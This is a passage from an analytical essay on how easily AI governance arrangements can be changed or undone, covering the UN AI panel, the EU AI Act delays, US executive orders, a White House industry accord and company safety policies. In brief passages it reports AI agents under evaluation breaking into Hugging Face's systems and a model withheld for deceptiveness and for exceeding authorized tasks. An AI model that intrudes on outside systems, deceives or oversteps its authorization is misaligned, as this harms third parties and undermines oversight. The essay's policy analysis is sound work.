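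Some governments also objected to budget proposals that seemed to favour one timetable, so the meeting ended without a budget for 2027. A Chilean delegate explained that without one, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it had. In early December an online meeting agreed on a partial budget and put off the timetable again, until March 2027. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December meeting reports that the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called the result a "severe compromise". A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries had been able to take part. The main advantage of such a slow procedure is that every government has had its say, and low participation undermines that.

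Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* reports that one former author thinks some countries are delaying to play down climate science. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30* accepts that some of the concerns about capacity are genuine. Either way, a government that can't change the scientists' conclusions can still affect when they are published. The same governments adopted the reforms of 2010 to 2012 by consensus, so the consensus rule alone doesn't explain the deadlock. They all wanted to repair the panel's reputation then, but now they disagree about how much its reports should influence the stocktake.

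### Forty experts and a short resolution

People quickly called the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI an "IPCC for AI", as Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes, but governments have a much smaller role in it than in the IPCC. Its founding text, resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, is only four pages long. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must publish one summary report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and can add shorter briefs when they think it necessary. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI.

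The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. More than 2,600 people applied for the first 40 places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, therefore have only four members between them.

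The resolution gives the panel no budget of its own. The UN supplies staff "within existing resources", and donors may contribute if they do so publicly. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, helped pay for the panel's first report.

The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, can change the panel's terms or abolish it with another resolution. The founding resolution specifically allows the Assembly to decide whether the terms should continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, in the session that begins in September 2027. If the Assembly decides nothing, the panel presumably continues, since the resolution has no expiry date and the UN describes the panel as "standing".

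The members' terms are a less obvious weakness. All 40 end on 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The resolution doesn't mention reappointment or staggered terms. If the Assembly deadlocked over successors, the panel could lose every member on the same day, even though the panel itself has no end date. Replacing about a third of the members each year would avoid this and keep some experienced people on the panel.

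### A report in four months

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The report summarizes existing research, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes it as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they make major decisions about AI but may be too late by the time they have it. A final chapter lists questions that researchers can't yet answer with confidence, such as how AI will affect employment.

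The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first brief on 21 September. It dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarises the findings. The members concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents, but they did not predict a severe loss of control. They released the brief as an "advance unedited version" to have it ready for world leaders arriving in New York.

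This is extremely fast by IPCC standards. The preliminary report cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows roughly three- to eightfold in a year. If the trend lasted, it would grow at least 1,200-fold over a six-year cycle. By the end of the cycle, the chapters written first would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

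Publishing more often leaves less time to catch mistakes. Suppose a careful report appears every six years with 2 errors, and a hurried one appears every year with 5. In a fast-moving field, new evidence might overturn 4 of a report's claims each year. The six-year report is three years old on average, so it would typically contain 12 outdated claims and 2 errors, or 14 false claims. The annual report is six months old on average, so it would typically contain 2 outdated claims and 5 errors, or 7 false claims. If new evidence overturned only one claim every five years, the careful report would do better, with 2.6 false claims against 5.1.

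AI is much closer to the fast-moving case, so the annual schedule seems right. It also gives the panel a regular chance to correct its errors, though somebody still has to notice them. The panel's two publications so far show that it can work quickly, but it is too early to know how well its conclusions will hold up.

### Independence and political legitimacy

Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization, used to represent a group of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that scientists and the public will doubt a panel's findings if governments are too involved, but that governments may ignore the panel if they are not involved at all.

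The negotiators disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the AI panel. Developing countries wanted more influence over nominations and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any such link. Because governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, they adopted a vague resolution with no rules on how the panel should work. In the IPCC, all member governments jointly decide on conflicts of interest, the approval of reports and similar matters. The AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to settle these questions themselves, with little experience of UN procedure.

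Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but Oweke doubts this is achievable. Four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology firm. But excluding all such people would also exclude many of the researchers who understand the newest models.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, accept the panel members' integrity but want to see the safeguards. The preliminary report lists donors but not the amounts or conditions of their gifts, and includes no declarations of members' interests. In it, the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, yet uses much evidence from developers. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, show where members disagree, and set up a standing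 committee on conflicts of interest. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so their criticism is hard to dismiss as hostile. In September, Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

The IPCC strengthened rules like these only after the glacier affair. The AI panel could adopt most of them now, before it makes an embarrassing mistake.

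The UN says it does not review or approve the AI panel's findings, so government delegations cannot soften the wording as they can in the IPCC. But this also means that no government has endorsed the findings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise that would let a separate advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes. Objectors could then disagree publicly without deleting what the scientists wrote. This process would be much faster than approval by consensus, though governments would be less committed to the result.

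Another possibility is to let different bodies balance broad participation against speed and common purpose in different ways. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) reported on a meeting of experts who concluded that including more countries and interests wins political support but sacrifices speed and a clear common purpose.

### A definition without people

Small changes in wording can matter, as the panel's definition of AI shows. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares it with earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with varying levels of autonomy, but it dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored "designed to operate" in 2024. The panel's definition omits both phrases and describes machine systems that "perceive,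 learn and act" and learn from experience.

Salvaggio argues that this wording makes AI sound as if it came from nowhere. Governments that adopt it may pay too little attention to the people who build and deploy the systems. He accepts that some vagueness can stop a definition from going out of date, but sees no reason for it to leave out the developers.

The objection is partly right. A definition of a technology doesn't determine who is responsible for it, and a law could define a car without mentioning manufacturers and still hold them liable. As Salvaggio notes, the preliminary report states elsewhere that the main causes of harm are decisions about design and deployment. But lawmakers often copy definitions without the surrounding explanations. The panel can change its wording in next year's report, whereas a parliament that has put the old wording into law may take years to amend it.

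### Another report with the same chair

The British government began a global assessment before the UN panel did. At a summit in November 2023, it announced what became the International AI Safety Report and commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. A second full report followed in February 2026.

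| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Two UN organizations, 1988 | UN General Assembly, 2025 | British government, 2023 |
| Subject | Climate change | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses | Safety of advanced AI |
| Role of governments in the text | Approve the summary line by line | None | Their nominees advise the chair |
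| Usual interval | Five to seven years | One year, plus briefs | About one year |
| Who could end it | Its member governments | The General Assembly | Its sponsor |

The rules for the safety report suit a subject that changes quickly. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* lets authors cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed, requires them to explain where and why experts disagree, and bars them from recommending policies. The report's narrower subject also makes it easier to write than one that has to cover everything from farming to children's rights. But the report depends heavily on one sponsor, and a change of government in London could end it.

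The two reports are not independent. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, whose preliminary report cites the safety report when it describes the evidence dilemma. If Bengio or the studies that both groups rely on are wrong about something, both reports may contain the same mistake. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be. It would be stronger evidence if one of the reports had a different chair.

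### Is advice flexible because it binds no one?

The UN's AI panel can publish a new conclusion in a few months, and no state has to ratify it or give anything up. But the IPCC's reports don't bind anyone either, and its member governments have fought over the timetable for nearly three years. They care because the reports feed into a stocktake that influences national targets and climate finance. Governments have a reason to control advice once other decisions depend on it.

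When the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its AI panel in February 2026, the American representative said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies", according to the Inquirer. The panel has no authority over AI, but the Americans may have expected its findings to influence other countries' rules.

Governments that promise to leave a panel alone may also have a reason to break that promise later. It is easy to support independent scientists before anyone knows what they will conclude. But by the time the Assembly considers the panel's future, governments should have seen the preliminary report, at least one brief and the first full annual report, which is due in May 2027. Those that dislike the findings will have a motive to cut the panel's support or narrow its mandate.

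An AI treaty would put more pressure on its expert panel if the panel's findings triggered changes in a training limit. Companies and governments would lobby the experts, who might become more cautious in what they wrote. Consensus is also the wrong standard for some of these decisions. Suppose a government would lose 10 by tightening a limit unnecessarily and 100 by leaving a dangerous limit in place. At a 20% chance of danger, tightening has an expected loss of 8 and waiting has an expected loss of 20, so the government should tighten. Yet the IPCC's scale calls a 20% chance "unlikely", and a summary of what most experts believed might not mention the danger. An AI panel should therefore report probabilities and minority views, and leave governments to decide how much risk to accept.

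The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to review their controls at least every four years using reports from expert panels. The panels' advice is not binding, and the parties vote on any adjustment. An AI treaty could require members to vote within 60 days of a warning from its panel, while leaving them free to vote as they chose.

The UN panel couldn't do this job under its present mandate, which is to assess existing research. A treaty's panel would also need to know about dangerous abilities in unreleased models, which would require access to the models or to the people who test them.

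## National laws and company promises: who can undo them

An expert panel that wanted to test unreleased models would have to ask for access from the developers or from one of the few governments that already have it. No treaty yet limits the training of frontier models. The existing rules are national laws, presidential orders and company promises, and they differ greatly in who can undo them.

| Instrument | Who can change it | How long a change takes | What the change costs |
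|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | About eight months for the EU's AI Act | Public votes and bargaining with opponents |
| Technical update under a statute | An executive body, unless legislators object | Three to six months after adoption in the EU | The risk of a veto |
| Executive order | The president | A day | Very little for a new president |
| Agency without a statute | The minister in charge | A day | Experienced staff, if they leave |
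| Voluntary accord | Each signatory, for itself | A day | Embarrassment, and perhaps a tougher law |
| Company policy | The company's board | A day | Criticism from staff, customers and the press |
| Company charter | Usually directors and stockholders | Weeks or months | A formal vote |

### A statute with an adjustable number

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Under separate rules for general-purpose models, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must test it, secure it and report serious incidents. Crossing this threshold brings extra duties but no ban, so changing the threshold should be less contentious than changing a treaty's training limit.

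The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the threshold without a new law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, sets out the current terms of this power. Once the Commission notifies a change, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can also revoke the power. It runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal in time, much like the "red light" extension that some states wanted for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

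At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by about a quarter in three months, so lowering the threshold would still achieve most of its purpose. But the Commission could also use the same procedure to raise it.

The act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and to evaluate the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission doesn't have to propose changes after these reviews. The first big revision came long before the first full evaluation was due.

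### Why the EU postponed its rules

The duties for most high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Parliament adopted its own version by 569 votes to 45. The final law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start. It made the first formal amendments to the act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

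The duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The threshold for general-purpose models and the duties attached to it stayed in place.

The charitable view is that legislators revised the law because of what they had learned. The technical standards that would have told companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. The European Union's amending law cites both delays as reasons and says that the burden on companies was heavier than expected. Legislators also tightened some rules, which they probably wouldn't have done if they only wanted to please industry. They banned AI systems that make images of child sexual abuse, or sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the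 Commission's AI Office gained stronger powers to inspect and enforce.

The less charitable view is that the EU broke a promise that careful companies had relied on. The new information was mostly that the EU itself was late, and legislators who can postpone a law whenever preparations slip have less reason to prepare. Companies that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained nothing over rivals that had waited.

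Suppose it costs a company 10 to prepare now. Waiting will cost it 16 for a rushed job if the new deadline holds, but only 8 if legislators postpone the deadline again. If the chance of another delay is 50%, waiting costs 12 on average and the company prepares now, but if the chance is 80%, waiting costs 9.6 on average and the company waits. If many companies reason this way, few will be ready in 2027, and legislators will have another argument for delay.

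Some effects of the postponement will also outlast it. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can go on selling new units of the same model. A developer could therefore release a system in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting the new requirements. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.)

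On balance, the delay looks more like learning than giving in, because enforcing the duties without standards or supervisors would have produced arbitrary results. The exemption for existing products is harder to defend. The year 2027 will be a better test, because if the standards are ready and legislators postpone the duties again, late standards can't be the reason.

The Commission had proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or guidance were available, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The dates now in the law would have been the latest possible start dates. If the Commission had given its confirmation on 1 October 2026, most of the duties would have applied from 1 April 2027, eight months earlier than they now will. Fixed dates do help companies plan, which is why Parliament preferred them, but the standards may still not be ready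 in time. Legislators could have removed the excuse for another delay by writing simpler duties to apply if the standards were late again.

Statutes elsewhere have proved no more permanent. Colorado replaced its AI act in May 2026 (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026, *Between Niti and Nyaya*). The original act's main duties had been due to start the following month.

### Orders that last as long as a president

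President Biden's order requiring developers to report their largest models lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). He did not need a vote or his opponents' agreement to do so.

Trump has since shown that he understands the weakness. On 29 September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced. He also asked Congress to write the new term into law, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports. The next president could cancel the order in a day but would need Congress to repeal a law. (Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence will now have to explain that it doesn't cover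 every chatbot.)

Some executive rules survive a change of president. Since December 2020, federal agencies have had to keep an inventory of the AI they use. A 2024 memorandum also required them to tell people when AI was involved in a decision, let them opt out, and provide human review and appeals. Gaikwad and colleagues found that its April 2025 replacement kept the inventories, human oversight and appeals but removed the notice requirement and the right to opt out.

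The inventory probably lasted because it is useful to whoever runs the government. Notice benefited people who were scattered, many of whom would never have known that AI had affected them, so they could hardly organise to defend it. This fits Posen's argument that central banks keep their independence only when a powerful group wants them to.

### Two institutes with new names

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test advanced models. When they began, no statute fixed either institute's mission. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new instructions included resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

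Much of the American institute's work continued after the change, which Wallsten treats as the institute's end. By 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early versions of their models, and the center was to lead the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The British institute also kept testing models for dangerous abilities. An agency that ministers can redirect may survive a change of government that would have ended a more rigid one.

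But it is hard to rely on such an agency for any particular task. A company or foreign government that trusted the American institute to look for one kind of risk could not be sure it would still do so a year later. The job of arranging access to models could also move to another body. In June 2026 Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticises the framework's secrecy. If the government keeps the terms secret, outsiders can't tell when it changes them.

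A statute could protect the core of an agency's work, such as testing for biological and cyber risks, and let ministers set the other priorities. It could also require ministers to publish any change to the agency's mission and the reasons for it. Legislators might still cut the budget, but they would have to do so openly.

### An accord that nobody enforces

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is even easier to abandon. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

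- controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator who checks them independently
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump compared it to a constitution and called it "morally binding". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). But the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

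On 3 December the six companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last column below covers what outsiders could verify.

| Deadline | Promise | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety | Whether the company says it has one |
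| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company publishes it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls | The announcement itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Little, and a company that misses the date can say it tried |

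The accord is more credible than it was in September because it now sets dates. On 1 January, anyone can ask whether a company has an auditor, and a company without one will have to explain why.

Oddly, the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will presumably use. The companies will also write those standards, choose the auditor and pay for the audit, whereas an accountant checks a company's books against rules that somebody else wrote. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. It would help if each company had to publish its standards and publicly explain why it dismissed an auditor.

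Earlier voluntary commitments, which seven companies made at the Biden White House in July 2023, had similar gaps. Some called for outside oversight, but AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) noted that they didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Four of the seven companies signed the new accord, but Amazon and Microsoft did not.

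Voluntary promises can still work if breaking them would bring on a law that companies like less. The accord mentions that governments might eventually turn its measures into laws or regulations. That threat is weak at present because Trump opposes new AI legislation and Congress is deadlocked, but it may become stronger. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The 120 days end in mid-February, about two weeks after the companies' last deadline, so officials could take the companies' performance into account.

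### What Anthropic promised, and what it took back

Companies had written their own safety policies long before the accord. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a good example because the company has revised it several times in public. The original version set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. Anthropic would pause training if the safeguards weren't ready.

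| Version | What it added | What it removed or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safety levels, a promise to pause, and tests at least every three months | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Specific dangerous abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and written reports to justify decisions | The interval for routine tests, which rose to six months |
| 2.2, May 2025 | A clearer scope for the level 3 security rules | Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders, at level 3 |
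| 3.0, February 2026 | A public roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports, and outside review in some cases | The promise to pause regardless of what competitors do |

Anthropic seems to have made some of these changes because of what it learned from applying the policy. It had found the first version too rigid in places, and admitted in 2024 that it had completed one set of tests three days late. A slightly longer interval between tests does little harm if the tests are better.

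The timing of other changes is more suspicious. The company narrowed its level 3 security rules about a week before it released its first model under them. By then it had also dropped a promise to define level 4 before training a level 3 model. When a company changes a rule just as it starts to apply, outsiders have little reason to trust the next one, even though protecting weights against a skilled insider may be too hard for any company at present.

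The change in version 3.0 matters most. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. Anthropic now says it would consider delaying development if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also lists the safeguards it believes the whole industry should adopt.

Kaplan's argument is reasonable, and it was just as reasonable in 2023. A company that pauses alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, who may take fewer precautions. The original promise was therefore time-inconsistent. Anthropic could gain trust by making it when dangerous models were still years away, and had good reason to withdraw it once they were close. A promise to pause if the other leading developers also paused would have been more believable from the start, though somebody would have had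 to check that the others had paused.

The promises that Anthropic added in 2026 mostly concern disclosure. Federal agencies likewise kept their inventories but no longer have a duty to notify people. Duties to report seem to last longer than duties to stop, probably because they are easier to keep. They are still useful, because outsiders need the information to notice when a company lowers its standards.

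### A trust with no end date

Under the original policy, Anthropic's board could approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no direct financial stake in the company. The trust has no veto over the policy, but it elects a majority of the board, so it could in principle replace directors who weakened the policy too much.

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. According to *Fortune*, a single share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, would afterwards carry 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors the trust elects. The founders would lose this control if fewer than three of them remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

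The question of who can amend Anthropic's trust matters more than its lack of an end date. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it called the design experimental and included a "failsafe" that let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power over the board. This is a sensible approach to an untested design, because mistakes are easy to correct early on and the trust becomes better protected from stockholders as the stakes grow.

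If a rule of this kind survives the listing and the founders' share counts towards it, the founders could block any change stockholders proposed but could not make one without others' votes. The trust would then be very secure while the founders supported it. Once their special share lapsed, the trust's protection would depend on ordinary investors, who may not want trustees to have the power to put safety ahead of profits. The trust could therefore be easier to weaken after the founders leave, when it might be needed most.

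A strong charter also doesn't guarantee a strong policy, because it protects the people who make decisions rather than any particular decision. The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Its trustees may have agreed with Kaplan, or they may have thought the matter wasn't worth a fight with the board.

### When OpenAI held back a model

A policy that a company can change in a day may still restrain it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads its safety work, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI could have lowered its standards or called the results acceptable, but it gave up the release despite fierce competition.

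OpenAI had behaved differently a few months earlier. Its executives had dismissed internal warnings before its models began to break into outside systems, according to a *New York Times* report that Basu recounts. By September the company was under heavy scrutiny for the break-ins and faced a lawsuit over the one at Hugging Face. Releasing a model that had failed its alignment tests would have put its reputation at great risk, whatever its policy required.

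A rough calculation shows how much outside scrutiny affects what we can learn when a company shelves a failing model. Suppose we think it equally likely that the company's policy is serious or just for show, and that a serious company would shelve a failing model 80% of the time. In a quiet year, a company whose policy is just for show would do so only 5% of the time, so a shelved model would raise our confidence that the policy is serious from 50% to 94%. Under intense scrutiny, a company whose policy is just for show might shelve the model 30% of the time, and our confidence would rise only to 73%.

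The episode is therefore moderately good evidence that a changeable policy can bind a company. OpenAI's losses were also limited, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would come if a model failed its safety tests when no replacement was nearly ready and a rival had just taken the lead.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. These are sensible conditions for an escape clause, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

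### Holding companies to their own policies

A law can make a company follow its current policy without stopping the company from changing it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They may change the framework, but they must publish and explain any significant change within 30 days. A company can still weaken its promises, but it can't lawfully do so in secret or ignore a promise it has left in place.

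The penalty is small for companies of this size. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, while OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion in September 2026. A company would readily pay the fine if the violation let it release a valuable model a week early. The law's survival also depends on Congress. Duball notes that Congress has tried to override state AI rules, though it has not yet succeeded.

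The EU's amending law contains a stronger version of the idea. If the AI Office is investigating a company, the company can offer commitments, and the office can make them legally binding. The office can reopen the case if the company breaks a commitment, if it gave misleading information, or if the facts change materially. A company that ignores a binding commitment can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it does so. For a company with sales of €36.5 billion a year, that is up to €5 million a day.

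Such a commitment is far more credible than a company policy, because the company can't release itself from it, and it is far easier to revise than a statute. Its main limitation is that the procedure applies only to certain AI systems that the office supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and only after the office has opened proceedings.
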